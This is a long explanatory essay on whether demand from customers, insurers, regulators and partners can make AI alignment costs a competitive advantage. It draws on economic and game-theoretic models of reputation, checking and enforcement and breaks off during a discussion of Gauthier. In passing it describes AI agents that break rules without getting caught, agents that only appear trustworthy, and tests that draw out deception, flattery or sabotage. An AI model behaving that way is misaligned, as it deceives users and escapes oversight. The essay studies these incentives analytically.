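# When demand from customers, insurers, regulators and partners makes costly values a competitive advantage

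## How a cost of having values could become an advantage

Two AI systems with the same abilities can behave differently. One might decline to help with a weapon, admit when it does not know an answer, and keep to the law even where breaking it would finish a task sooner, while the other does none of this. Such good conduct usually has drawbacks. Developers spend money on training it in, safety checks slow a system down, and a system that refuses some requests does less for its users. *Value overhead* is the extra cost or lost performance that a system bears because it has certain values or constraints. People who work on AI safety more often speak of an *alignment tax*, which is the cost of making a system aligned, so that it reliably does what people want of it, compared with an unaligned version of the same system.

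Under competition, that cost should count against the better-behaved system. Companies buy whatever does the job for less, developers copy what sells, and the costly trait soon becomes rare. But costly traits sometimes thrive in markets. Volvo built its brand by advertising crumple zones and airbags for decades, though they make cars more expensive to build. Something similar could happen with AI if selectors want good conduct enough to accept its cost. A *selector* is anyone whose choice decides which systems spread, whether a customer, an insurer, a regulator, or a partner deciding whom to work with.

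### What the overhead consists of

Jan Leike worked on alignment at OpenAI and now leads that work at Anthropic. His essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, from the early days of commercial chatbots, divides the cost of alignment into three kinds. A performance tax is a drop in what the system can do compared with an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the money and effort spent on alignment, including researchers' time, computing and pay for the people who rate a model's answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time needed to turn a raw trained model into one fit for release.

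Leike put rough figures on the last two, using the example of InstructGPT, the version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. He guessed that it cost 5–20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop. The alignment work took about nine months the first time, and about three once the tools and data existed. Most of the development cost did not depend on the size of the model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2024 that around 8% of the company worked directly on security, CIO Dive reported, which is a later and cruder measure of the same kind of spending.

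Lost performance is harder to price, but Leike proposed a way to convert it into a computing cost, which a company can compare with its prices. If the aligned model does worse at some task but catches up when it produces several answers and keeps the best one, the tax is the extra computing. A model that must always make two attempts where the unaligned model makes one ("best-of-2") has a tax of 100%. Leike put the tax at 40% for a model that needs best-of-4 on a tenth of its tasks, but counting only the extra attempts, as in the first example, gives 30%.

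Leike thought that competition makes such costs hard to sustain. If several companies start from equally capable raw models and one of them accepts a performance tax on coding, for example, customers who care about coding have a reason to go elsewhere. Businesses that use a model through a programming interface can switch suppliers easily, so he suspected that even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in the long run. A monopolist would feel some of the same pressure, because a weaker product is worth less to its buyers and every month of delay loses sales.

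Leike's example is from 2022, when OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with cautious restrictions, which prevented some legitimate uses. Two competitors, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, launched with fewer restrictions and spread more widely. Leike called this only a correlation, because the products differed in other respects. For instance, anyone could download Stable Diffusion and run it for free, which by itself may explain much of its spread.

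### When the safer system is simply better

Some alignment work has no downside for customers and even pleases them. A raw language model is trained to continue text, not to help the person who wrote it. To make InstructGPT more helpful, OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model is trained to give the kind they prefer. Leike reported that human judges preferred a small InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

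Alignment researchers call it a *negative alignment tax* when work that makes a system safer also makes it more capable. A related term, *alignment windfall*, means an investment that a company expects both to help align far more powerful future AI and to raise its own profits within about three to twelve months. Developers don't need goodwill to adopt techniques like these. The leading developers all adopted training on human feedback, and a developer that cared only about sales would have done so too.

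Critics reply that the comparison combines two effects of training on human feedback. The training teaches a model to be helpful, which customers pay for, and to refuse harmful requests, which some of them resent. Leike's own preference figures leave out the effect of content restrictions. A developer could train for helpfulness without the refusals and still get the whole commercial gain. A longer-term objection is that alignment research may improve AI systems on average, and repeatedly bring commercial gains, without closing the gap that matters, because the cheapest dangerous system may still cost less to build than the cheapest safe one.

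If a buyer who cared nothing about the trait would still prefer the system, the advantage is a windfall, and the technique is worth using even without demand for the trait. Otherwise, any advantage is a reward for values, and the trait lasts only where selectors want it strongly enough, either for its own sake or for the protection it gives them.

### How much demand a trait needs

The arithmetic is short. Take a seller who earns a margin of 10 on each customer, and a trait that costs 1 per customer. With 1,000 customers the seller earns 10,000 without the trait. With it, each customer brings in 9, so the seller needs 1,112 customers to come out ahead. The customer base has to grow by more than one ninth, or about 11%. In general, if *m* is the margin and *c* the overhead per customer, the trait pays when

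growth > *c* / (*m* − *c*).

The required growth rises faster than the overhead. At a margin of 10, an overhead of 2 requires 25% more customers, and an overhead of 5 requires twice as many. At a margin of 2, an overhead of only 1 also requires the seller to double its sales. This is the central argument against costly values, because price competition squeezes margins, and once the margin falls to the overhead, no amount of new business is enough.

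Growth here means net growth, after subtracting customers who leave because of the trait. A seller who loses 5% of its base because refusals irritate customers therefore has to attract newcomers worth more than 16%. A single decision can both drive customers away and attract new ones. When Anthropic refused to allow its models in autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude and OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours, while Claude climbed to the top of Apple's download charts, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026).

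Costs that do not grow with sales take a smaller share of a larger seller's profit. If each customer brings in a profit of 10, a development tax of 1,000 takes a tenth of the profit of a seller with 1,000 customers, but a thousandth of the profit of one with 100,000. A trust premium (the extra price, sales or access that comes from a reputation for trustworthiness) can therefore cover a large company's fixed safety work even when it would be far too small to do so for a newcomer.

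Each selector changes a different part of the calculation. Customers can supply the required growth, or restore the margin by paying a higher price. An insurer can lower the overhead. If it charges 0.6 less per customer to cover a well-behaved system, the overhead falls from 1 to 0.4 and the required growth falls from 11% to about 4%. It can also refuse to cover a badly behaved system. Regulators can use fines, mandatory tests or a ban to reduce what the unconstrained seller earns, and a rule that costs that seller 1 per customer cancels the handicap entirely. Cooperation partners decide who gets to trade, share data or take on delegated work. Job candidates are also cooperation partners, since they choose whom to work with.

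### Why it matters how common the trait already is

The break-even rule assumes that rivals don't change. But once a trait becomes profitable, they can copy it, and its payoff then depends on the share of sellers who have it. Biologists and game theorists call this *frequency dependence*. It is negative if the payoff falls as the trait spreads, and positive if the payoff rises.

Customers who want honesty tend to produce the negative kind, in which the advantage of being honest shrinks as more sellers become honest. Suppose ten sellers share 1,000 customers. Fifty customers insist on an honest system and split evenly among the sellers that offer one. The other 950 do not care and spread evenly over all ten sellers, 95 to each. Assume the same margin of 10 per customer, and the same overhead of 1 per customer for honest sellers. A lone honest seller then serves 145 customers and earns 1,305,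 while each rival earns 950. With four honest sellers, each earns 967.50, still slightly more than the rest. A fifth would earn only 945, less than the 950 it earns now, so honesty stops spreading at four sellers even though no one has changed their mind about its worth.

Between partners, the advantage of honesty can instead grow as more agents become honest. Suppose two honest agents who work together can skip costly checks on each other and save 3 each, an honest agent saves nothing with a dishonest partner, and honesty costs 1 per deal. If agents meet at random, honesty is profitable on average only when more than a third of them are already honest. It spreads above that share and dwindles below it. A trait like this can therefore fail to spread when few agents have it, even if everyone would be better off if all had it.

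### Three positions on AI

Anthropic is the best-known advocate of the view that trust can be a competitive advantage. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives the aim as "to make safety something on which AI companies compete", which the company calls a race to the top. "Businesses value trust and reliability," Amodei told the journalist Jeremy Kahn. Kahn's profile of the company, *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (Kahn, 2025), describes safety as a selling point with corporate customers, though one that is hard to separate from Claude's strength at coding. The mechanism Amodei describes most concretely, however, involves recruits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he recalls asking people who joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they had turned down. Those companies, he writes, almost always took more interest in the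 practice afterward. He adds that a similar dynamic "sometimes" works through customers or the media.

Anthropic (2026) reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules from 2023 that ties stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, counts eleven other companies that have since done so. But publishing a framework costs much less than implementing the safeguards it describes, and the spread of frameworks does not show that any customer paid for those safeguards. Amodei also writes that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, so by his account the company has not always recovered the cost of its values through sales.

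Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, offers a variant of the optimistic view in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (2026). Rinehart argues that the pressure to release models has itself given companies strong reasons to build better alignment tools, and cites results from an automated tester that tries to draw deception, flattery or sabotage out of a model. Misaligned behaviour on this test fell substantially at Anthropic during 2025, and Google and OpenAI made progress too. Rinehart calls Elon Musk's company xAI "a different story altogether", which is a problem for the argument because xAI faced the same competition.

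The opposing view is that competition eliminates such traits. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, makes the fullest case for it in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), which draws on evolutionary theory. Natural selection needs only three conditions: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet all three, because companies customise models, build on old ones and copy whatever succeeds. He then compares an agent that follows the rule "never break the law" with one that follows "don't get caught breaking the law". The second can do everything the first can, plus a few profitable things that the first cannot, so it should generally win. He accepts that economic incentives for safety exist but thinks the desire for performance outweighs them. He also does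 not expect a population of altruists to last, because the first selfish arrivals can exploit the others' generosity.

A lax agent's extra options give it an advantage as long as everyone treats it and the stricter agent alike. If partners can tell the two apart, those options give them a reason to keep valuable work away from the lax agent, and the stricter agent may end up with more work. Hendrycks can answer that agents that only *appear* useful also spread, so selectors may reward agents that seem to have a trait but lack it.

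Max Tegmark, the physicist who founded the AI-risk campaign group the Future of Life Institute, draws a similar conclusion from how companies behave. After Anthropic narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a dangerous model, he told Axios that all the labs "succumb to the incentives". Late in 2025, a panel of academics and governance experts graded eight AI companies on safety, and the best received a C+. Tegmark blamed a lack of regulation, according to Fortune (2025). In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies likewise wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

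Researchers who model AI governance formally fall between these camps. They generally find that demand can sustain costly values only when someone checks for them and someone punishes their absence. Otherwise, a seller who falsely claims to have the values attracts the same customers as one who has them, and avoids the expense. Suppose pretending saves 1 per customer each year and carries a 5% annual chance of being caught. Exposure must then cost the pretender more than 20 per customer, or two years of margin, before having the values is cheaper than faking them.

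Even perfect checking would leave out harm to bystanders, which economists call an *externality*. Buyers have little reason to pay to protect strangers. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a model in which firms may keep racing toward human-level AI even when they expect reaching it to leave them worse off. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm just as hard if it stayed out of the race.

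The camps agree on policy more than their slogans suggest. Tegmark thinks the race might never have escalated if companies had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law, and Amodei now proposes legislation with mandatory risk assessments and outside testing. *Don't rely on a race to the top*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that competition brings some safety improvements but notes that Meta published its safety framework 17 months after Anthropic. The essay calls for regulation to raise the minimum standard for the slowest company, because one careless developer can cause the harm that all the others worked to prevent.

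How far demand can go without law also depends on how much a company's safeguards cost. Anthropic says it could maintain its present safeguards, including filters against help with biological and chemical weapons, alone and at reasonable cost. For more capable models, it expects to need protection against theft by the most skilled state hackers. It cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that such security is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from the national security community. If a company cannot build a safeguard by itself, revenue from more customers will not be enough to provide it.

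## Models of buyers who cannot see safety directly

Customers who want a careful AI system often can't recognise one, contrary to the assumption behind the break-even arithmetic. A company choosing between two systems can compare their prices and try each on a few hundred tasks, but a trial that short is unlikely to show how either behaves on the one task in ten thousand where a mistake would be ruinous, and it doesn't show how thoroughly the developer tested the system before release. Economists have studied markets with this problem for more than fifty years, and since 2024 a group around The Anh Han at Teesside University has built related models of AI.

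### Why careful sellers leave

In *The Market for "Lemons"*, the economist George Akerlof (1970) used second-hand cars to explain the problem. An owner knows whether a car is bad (a "lemon" in American slang), but a buyer can't tell. Good and bad cars therefore sell for the same price, which reflects the average quality of the cars on sale. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price. Once they withdraw, average quality falls, buyers offer less, and the owners of the next-best cars withdraw as well.

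This can continue until nobody trades. In Akerlof's example, car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so both could gain from every sale. But at a price of 1, only owners of cars with quality below 1 will sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so buyers refuse to pay 1. The same happens at every other price. If buyers could see quality and had enough money, every car would change hands, at an average gain of half a unit.

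A used car's quality is fixed, but AI developers choose how careful to be. Suppose a careful system costs 10 per customer to supply and a careless one costs 8. Customers would pay 13 for a system they knew to be careful and 8 for one they knew to be careless. If 60% of systems are careful and nobody can tell which, customers will pay up to 11 for any system. A careful seller then earns 1 per customer and a careless one earns 3, so careful sellers have a reason to cut corners. When fewer than 40% of systems are careful, the price falls below 10 and careful sellers lose money on every sale. Only careless systems are left, although every customer would have preferred to pay 11 for a careful one.

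Akerlof noted that when buyers judge products by their average quality, most of the return on a good product goes to the whole group of sellers rather than to the one who made it. An AI developer is in this position whenever customers blame an accident on AI in general rather than on a particular company. Dishonest selling also does damage beyond making customers overpay, because it prevents honest business from taking place.

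Akerlof's remedies help buyers tell sellers apart, or protect them when they can't. A guarantee moves the risk from the buyer to the seller, and a licence certifies a minimum level of skill. A brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate by no longer buying from that company, a threat that works only if the company has something to lose.

### The price of a reputation

An agent's *reputation* is what others believe about its future conduct based on its past conduct. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) asked when reputation can keep a seller honest without help from courts or regulators. Sellers in their model place no value on honesty for its own sake. Buyers are unusually effective because they discover a product's quality once they have used it, tell one another at no cost, and all refuse ever again to pay a high-quality price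 to a seller who cheated.

Even with such buyers, ordinary competition leads sellers to cheat. If rivals have pushed the price down to the cost of a good product, an honest seller makes no profit on future sales, so it loses nothing when its customers leave. It earns more by supplying a cheaper, lower-quality version once at the same price. Klein and Leffler concluded that sellers stay honest only if the price remains far enough above cost, and they likened the extra to "protection money". Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, also derived a premium that deters sellers from cutting quality, and added that it repays their investment in becoming trusted.

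To derive the smallest sufficient premium, let *cH* be the cost of supplying high quality for one period, and *cL* the cost of a low-quality version that looks the same. The discount factor *d* is the value today of one unit of money received one period from now. The *detection probability* *q* is the chance that buyers find out about a seller who cheats in a given period. In Klein and Leffler's model, buyers always find out, so *q* is 1.

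A seller who cheats for one period saves *cH* − *cL*. With probability *q*, buyers find out and the seller loses its premium, *p*, in every later period. That stream of lost premiums is worth *p* × *d* / (1 − *d*) today. Honesty pays if the expected loss is at least as large as the saving, which gives a minimum of

*p* = (*cH* − *cL*)(1 − *d*) / (*d* × *q*).

Suppose a careful product costs 10 to make, a careless one costs 8, and the discount factor is 0.9. If buyers always detect cheating, a premium of 0.22 is enough to deter it. If they detect it one time in ten, the seller needs a premium of 2.2. At one time in a hundred, the seller needs 22, which makes the price more than three times the cost of the careful product. The loss of 20 that made honesty worthwhile for the pretender described earlier is equivalent, at the same discount factor, to losing a premium of about 2.2 a year forever.

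When price competition squeezes margins, it also removes the seller's reason to do the careful work that customers have already paid for. A company with a comfortable margin for some other reason, such as a better product, may already earn enough to keep it honest, provided customers would leave after a scandal.

A less patient seller needs a larger premium. If *d* falls from 0.9 to 0.5, perhaps because the seller is short of cash, the premium with certain detection rises from 0.22 to 2. A higher minimum standard reduces the premium because cheating then saves less. If a mandatory test removed the worst systems and so raised the cost of the cheapest permitted one from 8 to 9, every premium in the example would halve.

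A price premium cannot keep a seller from cheating if everyone knows when the seller will leave the market. The seller will cheat in its last period, so buyers refuse to pay extra then. That leaves the seller with nothing to lose by cheating in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Klein and Leffler found that an uncertain end date avoids this problem. An AI developer that expected one breakthrough to settle the race would be close to the last-period case, since it would have little reason to care what customers thought afterwards.

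High premiums attract new sellers, who can't undercut the old ones because buyers take a low price as a sign that the seller means to cheat. In Klein and Leffler's model, sellers compete instead by spending on things that lose their value if customers leave, such as an expensive sign or a carpet cut to fit one shop. This spending works like collateral. Advertising can too, because it shows buyers how much the seller has staked on future sales. By this reasoning, an AI company's name is better collateral than its data centres, which it could rent to someone else.

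Buyers must also think the premium is worth paying. At a detection probability of one in a hundred, a customer who can buy the careless product for 8 would have to value the careful one at least 24 more than the careless one. Klein and Leffler acknowledged that the premium may exceed what better quality is worth to buyers. In that case, buyers choose the minimum quality and nobody supplies anything better.

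The theory suits some traits of an AI system better than others. Klein and Leffler had in mind qualities that a buyer notices in use, such as the noise of a motor. A customer will likewise notice if a model often invents facts. Protection against rare disasters is harder to judge even after years of use, which makes it what economists call a *credence good*. A system with a 1% yearly chance of disaster and one with a 0.1% chance look the same in most years. If buyers learn only from disasters and abandon any seller that has one, the premium in the example rises from 22 to about 25, because careful sellers sometimes lose their customers through bad luck.

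The incentive to provide good quality is even weaker because reputation rewards it only after a delay, as Shapiro (1982) showed in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*. If sellers choose their quality once and for all, and buyers' expectations are correct, quality is lower than it would be if buyers were fully informed.

### Buyers who bear only part of the harm

The models so far assume that the buyer suffers the harm from a bad product. With AI, much of the harm may fall on other people, as when a system helps someone attack a third party's network. Suppose a safeguard cuts the yearly chance of a loss of 1,000,000 from 1% to 0.1%, preventing an average of 9,000 of harm a year. A buyer who would bear 5% of the loss gains only 450 a year from the safeguard and will pay no more than that. If it costs 2,000 a year, the buyer won't buy it, even though it prevents more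 than four times as much harm as it costs. Better information won't change this decision, because the buyer already understands the situation correctly.

The two problems make each other worse. Suppose the safeguard costs only 300, so the buyer who gains 450 wants it. The seller must still earn a premium large enough to deter it from secretly omitting the safeguard. With a discount factor of 0.9 and certain detection, that premium is 33 and the buyer pays 333. If buyers detect the omission only one time in ten, the premium rises to 333 and the price to 633, so the buyer declines. This buyer will purchase only if the detection probability is at least 22%, while a buyer who bore the whole loss would still purchase at 0.4%.

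A trust premium can therefore work with much weaker monitoring when the customer is the likely victim. A hospital buying a diagnostic system has more reason to pay for accuracy than a marketing firm has to pay for protection against biological weapons. Liability rules can change this by shifting more of the loss onto the buyer or the seller. If the buyer bore half the loss, the same safeguard would be worth 4,500 to them.

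### Blind adopters and users who check

In the models above, buyers learn about cheating with a given probability and without effort. But checking takes effort, and people who trust a product tend to stop checking. In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) built their model around the decision whether to check. They define trust as checking less often. Users and developers meet for *r* rounds, and each developer supplies either a safe or an unsafe system throughout.

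Users follow one of five strategies. The table gives the developer's average earnings per round against each, where *b* is what a developer earns when someone uses its system, *c* is the extra cost of making it safe, and *v* is a penalty on unsafe developers.

| User | Behaviour | Safe developer earns | Unsafe developer earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind adopter | Always uses the system and never checks | *b* − *c* | *b* − *v* |
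| Refuser | Never uses it | −*c* | 0 |
| Constant checker | Starts by using it, checks every round, and stops after unsafe conduct | *b* − *c* | (*b* − *v*) / *r* |
| Earned truster | Checks until it has seen several safe rounds in a row, then only occasionally | *b* − *c* | (*b* − *v*) / *r* |
| Lasting distruster | Checks until it has seen several unsafe rounds in a row, then refuses and checks only occasionally | *b* − *c* | (*b* − *v*) / *r* |

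An unsafe developer gets one round of business from anyone who checks, and then loses them. From blind adopters it earns money in every round. If nobody refuses outright and *x* is the share of blind adopters, safe development earns more when

*b* − *c* > (*b* − *v*)(*x* + (1 − *x*) / *r*).

With *b* = 4, *c* = 1, ten rounds and no penalty, a safe developer earns 3 per round. An unsafe one earns 0.4 if everyone checks and 4 if nobody does, and it earns more than the safe developer once blind adopters exceed about 72% of users. A minority of checkers can therefore protect everyone else. If the penalty is larger than the cost of safety, the unsafe developer earns less than the safe one even from blind adopters.

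Longer relationships raise the share of blind adopters at which unsafe development wins, but only up to a point. This threshold is 50% with two rounds instead of ten, and no number of rounds can raise it above 75%. People who refuse to use AI because they distrust it lower the threshold, because they don't reward safe developers, who pay for safety whether or not anyone uses their systems. If a fifth of users refuse, unsafe development wins once blind adopters reach 52% of all users.

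The thresholds also hold only if checks never fail. If each check catches an unsafe system only one time in ten, an unsafe developer keeps a checking user for six or seven of the ten rounds on average, and the threshold falls from 72% to about 28%. For traits that are hard to observe, most customers would have to be vigilant.

Vigilance tends to undermine itself. When every developer is safe, a user who checks pays for the effort and learns nothing, so blind adopters do slightly better and others copy them. As their share grows, unsafe development becomes profitable again. Bashir and colleagues used a standard method from evolutionary game theory, in which strategies that earn more than average spread, to work out where this process can settle. They found three long-run outcomes:

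- Nobody uses AI and developers make it unsafe. This is stable if an unsafe system does its users more harm than good. No user gains by trying one, and no developer gains by making a safe system that nobody will use.
- Everybody uses AI without checking, and it is unsafe. This is stable if even an unsafe system is better for its users than none, and the penalty is smaller than the cost of safety.
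- Everybody uses AI without checking, and it is safe. This is stable only if the penalty exceeds the cost of safety.

In the safe outcome, users have stopped checking, and only the penalty deters developers from being unsafe. But Bashir and colleagues argue that checking must stay affordable, because it affects which outcome a market reaches. Even a penalty larger than the cost of safety doesn't rule out the first outcome, because developers with no users face no penalty. Users who begin cautiously and learn to trust can help the market avoid that outcome.

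In their simulations, the outcome depended on the cost of checking. They set the benefit of use at 4 for both sides, the cost of safety at 0.5 and the penalty at only 0.1, and made unsafe systems mildly harmful to users. When the checking cost was low, developers quickly became safe. At a checking cost of 0.5, safe and unsafe phases alternated. At a cost of 1, users stopped checking, developers then exploited them, and adoption collapsed. The safe phase at low checking cost calls for some caution, because the penalty was below the cost of safety and, by the paper's own stability conditions, no market in which every developer is safe can last indefinitely at those values.

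In a second set of simulations, 100 users and 100 developers learned by trial and error instead of copying one another. Safe behavior persisted at higher checking costs than in the first set, because learners who keep experimenting never abandon any strategy entirely. When they tried a random strategy 10% of the time, 56% of developers were still safe at a checking cost of 2. A few permanently suspicious users, such as professional testers, might have a similar effect in a market.

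The model favours trusting strategies by leaving out developers who behave well at first and cut corners once users relax, a temptation that Klein and Leffler analysed. Such a developer could easily exploit an earned truster, who in the simulations checks only a quarter of the time after three safe rounds.

### Regulators with interests of their own

In Bashir and colleagues' model, unsafe developers pay the penalty automatically whenever someone uses their system. In practice, a regulator has to catch them first, and it needs a reason to look. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) had already treated regulators as players who can enforce the rules or save the expense.

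In the basic version of the model, a regulator receives funding when users adopt AI, whether or not it enforces anything. Enforcement costs money, and punishing a developer costs more, so a regulator always does better by doing nothing. Developers then have no reason to pay for safety, and harsher punishments don't change this because no regulator imposes them. Users adopt the unsafe systems if these are still useful and avoid them otherwise.

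The first of two remedies Alalawi and colleagues tried is a reward for regulators who catch unsafe developers. The reward can start enforcement but has trouble sustaining it, because once developers comply, there is nobody left to catch and the regulator again saves money by stopping. In some simulations, enforcement and safety rise and fall in an endless cycle while users keep trusting.

The second remedy works through demand. Users know each regulator's record and adopt AI only where the regulator has a good one, so a lax regulator loses its funding, which is worth 4 in the simulations. If enforcement costs 0.5, regulators gain by enforcing even when every developer already complies, and the cycle stops. If it costs 5, the threat of losing 4 isn't enough to make them enforce, and users' caution reduces adoption without making AI safer.

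The result depends heavily on how regulators earn their income. It fits a private auditor that loses business when its certificates lose credibility. A public agency with a fixed budget wouldn't face the same pressure, and one whose income grew with AI sales might prefer to reassure users cheaply. The model also assumes that users can judge a regulator's competence, which may be no easier than judging a developer's.

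### Journalists as inspectors

*Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) adds commentators, such as journalists, who advise users for or against adoption. A commentator can either guess or pay to investigate, in which case the advice is always correct. Correct advice builds the commentator's reputation, and wrong advice damages it.

Investigating is worthwhile when the expected gain in reputation exceeds the cost. If every user follows the advice and a guess is wrong half the time, the expected gain is half the sum of the reward for being right and the damage from being wrong. If the damage is 1, any positive reward is enough at an investigation cost of 0.5, but the reward must exceed 9 at a cost of 5. Balabanova and colleagues found that factual reporting collapsed and unsafe development increased when both the reward and the damage were small.

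When commentators reliably investigated developers, the developers built safe systems even though regulators did nothing. An unsafe developer lost its users before it sold anything, while a safe one kept earning. When commentators investigated regulators instead, the results resembled those of the model with demanding users, including failures in some cases where enforcement was expensive.

This is the most optimistic of the models about demand without law, but only because it makes the strong assumption that an investigation raises *q* in the premium formula to 1. Good reporting does raise *q*, but a real journalist may spend months on an AI company and still not learn how its model behaves in rare situations. Readers must also act on what they learn. The case for soft regulation by the press is therefore stronger for broken promises that leave documents and witnesses than for hidden flaws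 in a model.

### Language models in the roles

In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had two language models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, play the regulator game. Three copies of the same model played the user, developer and regulator. Each copy read a description of the situation and the payoffs, then chose between two actions. Games lasted one round or ten.

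GPT-4o and Mistral Large players responded differently to the remedy that had worked best in theory, which was to let users make their trust depend on the regulator's record. In single-round games with this option, GPT-4o players tended to trust and comply. With Mistral Large, users withheld trust, developers built unsafe systems and regulators did not enforce the rules, even when enforcement would have reduced their payoff only slightly. Over ten rounds, GPT-4o's developers and regulators started out cooperative but became less so, while Mistral Large's cooperation dipped and then recovered.

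Buscemi and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis to test, that the players combined the payoffs with attitudes absorbed from their training text. The results are better evidence about these two models, both since superseded, than about how companies or officials behave. Replacing one language model with another reversed the main result, which is a reason to be careful about using simulated people as evidence.

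### Why none of these measures a market

The four AI models use illustrative values for the benefit of adoption and the cost of safety, not estimates from actual products, and their conclusions are sensitive to these values. With the "Trust or Check?" payoffs, safety loses once the share of blind adopters reaches 72% in the example above, about 89% with the cost and penalty from the paper's own simulations, and 28% with the example's values but unreliable checks. The models can show that cheaper checking helps, but not whether today's customers check enough.

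These models also leave out most of what makes a market competitive. Each user meets one developer and can only accept or reject its system. There are no prices, so nobody can pay extra for safety. Users also have no rival to switch to, so although a safe developer can keep its users longer than an unsafe one, it can't take customers from a competitor. Alalawi and colleagues acknowledge that real users would choose among systems, and Buscemi and colleagues note that compliance with safety rules might become "a value proposition for companies".

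Klein and Leffler's model includes prices and rival sellers, but it is also theoretical and assumes that news of cheating reaches every buyer. Applying it to AI would require estimating how often customers discover that a developer has cut corners and how much business the developer then loses.

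## Models of partners who choose whom to cooperate with

Unlike the users in the AI models of trust, a company looking for a supplier usually has several to choose from, and the suppliers know it. A supplier with a trait that lowers its earnings on each deal can then make up the loss if the trait brings it more deals or better partners. Biologists, philosophers and economists have modelled this kind of choice for decades. They agree that a costly constraint can be an advantage, but two of the best-known models lead to opposite conclusions about whether the advantage is greatest when the constraint is rare or when it is common.

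### How choice rewards helpfulness

Noë and Hammerstein (1994), in *Biological Markets*, compared cooperation between animals to trade. They looked at pairs whose members belong to different classes, such as males and females, or two species that help each other. Members of each class can choose among partners in the other class and compete with their own kind for the best ones, so how much a partner can ask for depends on supply and demand. Biologists had long recognised this choice and competition in mating, and Noë and Hammerstein argued that they matter in other kinds of cooperation too.

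Cleaner fish are a standard example. They eat parasites off larger fish, their clients, but would rather bite off the clients' protective mucus. A client can punish a bite by swimming away, which hurts the cleaner only if no other client is waiting.

Suppose ten clients each hire one cleaner a day. A job pays a cleaner 5, careful work costs the cleaner 1, and clients hire careless cleaners only when no careful ones are left. With twelve cleaners, all careless, each finds work five days out of six and earns 4.17 a day on average. A cleaner who became careful would work every day but earn only 4, so none has a reason to go first, though once three had switched, the rest would gain by following. With twenty cleaners, all careless, each earns 2.50 on average, and the first to become careful earns 4. Care then spreads to all twenty, who still share ten jobs and now earn 2 each, so the clients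 get the whole benefit.

Biologists use the term *competitive altruism*, which Gilbert Roberts introduced in the 1990s, for cases where candidates try to outdo one another in generosity. According to *Partner Choice Creates Competitive Altruism in Humans* (Barclay, 2007), public generosity can signal an intention to cooperate, which brings better access to partners and more cooperation from them. The reward goes to whoever is more generous than the others, so if two candidates compete for a partnership worth 5, each has a reason to give more than the other until they are giving up nearly 5. An outsider would see a lot of generosity and might not guess how little the winner gains from it.

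Roberts, Raihani and colleagues (2021), in *The benefits of being seen to help others*, discuss partner choice together with *indirect reciprocity*, in which someone who helps is later helped by a person other than the recipient. Jiborn (2007), in *Partial Compliance*, sets out a version of the model by Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund. In it, two strangers meet once, and one can help the other, who gains more than the helper loses. Everyone is publicly labelled innocent or guilty, and conditional cooperators help only the innocent. Under the rule Jiborn uses, a player becomes guilty by refusing to help someone innocent.

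Someone who refuses to help avoids a loss today but misses a benefit later if the next potential helper has heard about the refusal. If helping means giving up 1 and being helped is worth 4, helping is the better choice when the next potential helper hears about a refusal more than a quarter of the time. In this model, people need only a clean record to receive help and don't have to offer more than their rivals.

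### Gauthier's constrained maximisers

The philosopher David Gauthier wanted to answer the Foole, a character in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* who sees no reason to keep a promise when breaking it benefits him. Esmaeili (2021), in *Prisoner's Dilemma in Maximization constrained*, reconstructs Gauthier's answer, which is best known from his book *Morals by Agreement* (1986). The answer concerns the *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both cheat than if both cooperate.

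A *straightforward maximiser* does whatever is best for her given what others are doing, and so cheats. A *constrained maximiser* keeps to a fair joint plan with people she expects to keep to it too. With anyone else, including people she recognises as cheats, she acts as a straightforward maximiser would.

Cheats do better than constrained maximisers if nobody can tell the two types apart, because they gain from cheating as well as from cooperation. If everyone is transparent, constrained maximisers do better, because they cooperate with one another and cheats find nobody to exploit. Gauthier thought real people were "translucent", meaning that others can judge their disposition better than by guessing, but not with certainty.

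Gauthier puts the payoffs on a scale from 0, for a cooperator whom a cheat exploits, to 1, for the cheat who exploits her. In between lie *u′*, which each player gets when nobody cooperates, and the larger *u″*, which each gets when both do. Three probabilities matter:

- *r* is the share of constrained maximisers in the population.
- *p* is the chance that two constrained maximisers who meet recognise each other and cooperate.
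- *q* is the chance that a constrained maximiser who meets a cheat fails to recognise him while he recognises her, so that he exploits her.

A constrained maximiser can always expect *u′*. She gains *u″* − *u′* when she meets one of her own kind and they recognise each other, and loses *u′* when a cheat exploits her. Her average payoff is

*u′* + *rp*(*u″* − *u′*) − (1 − *r*)*qu′*.

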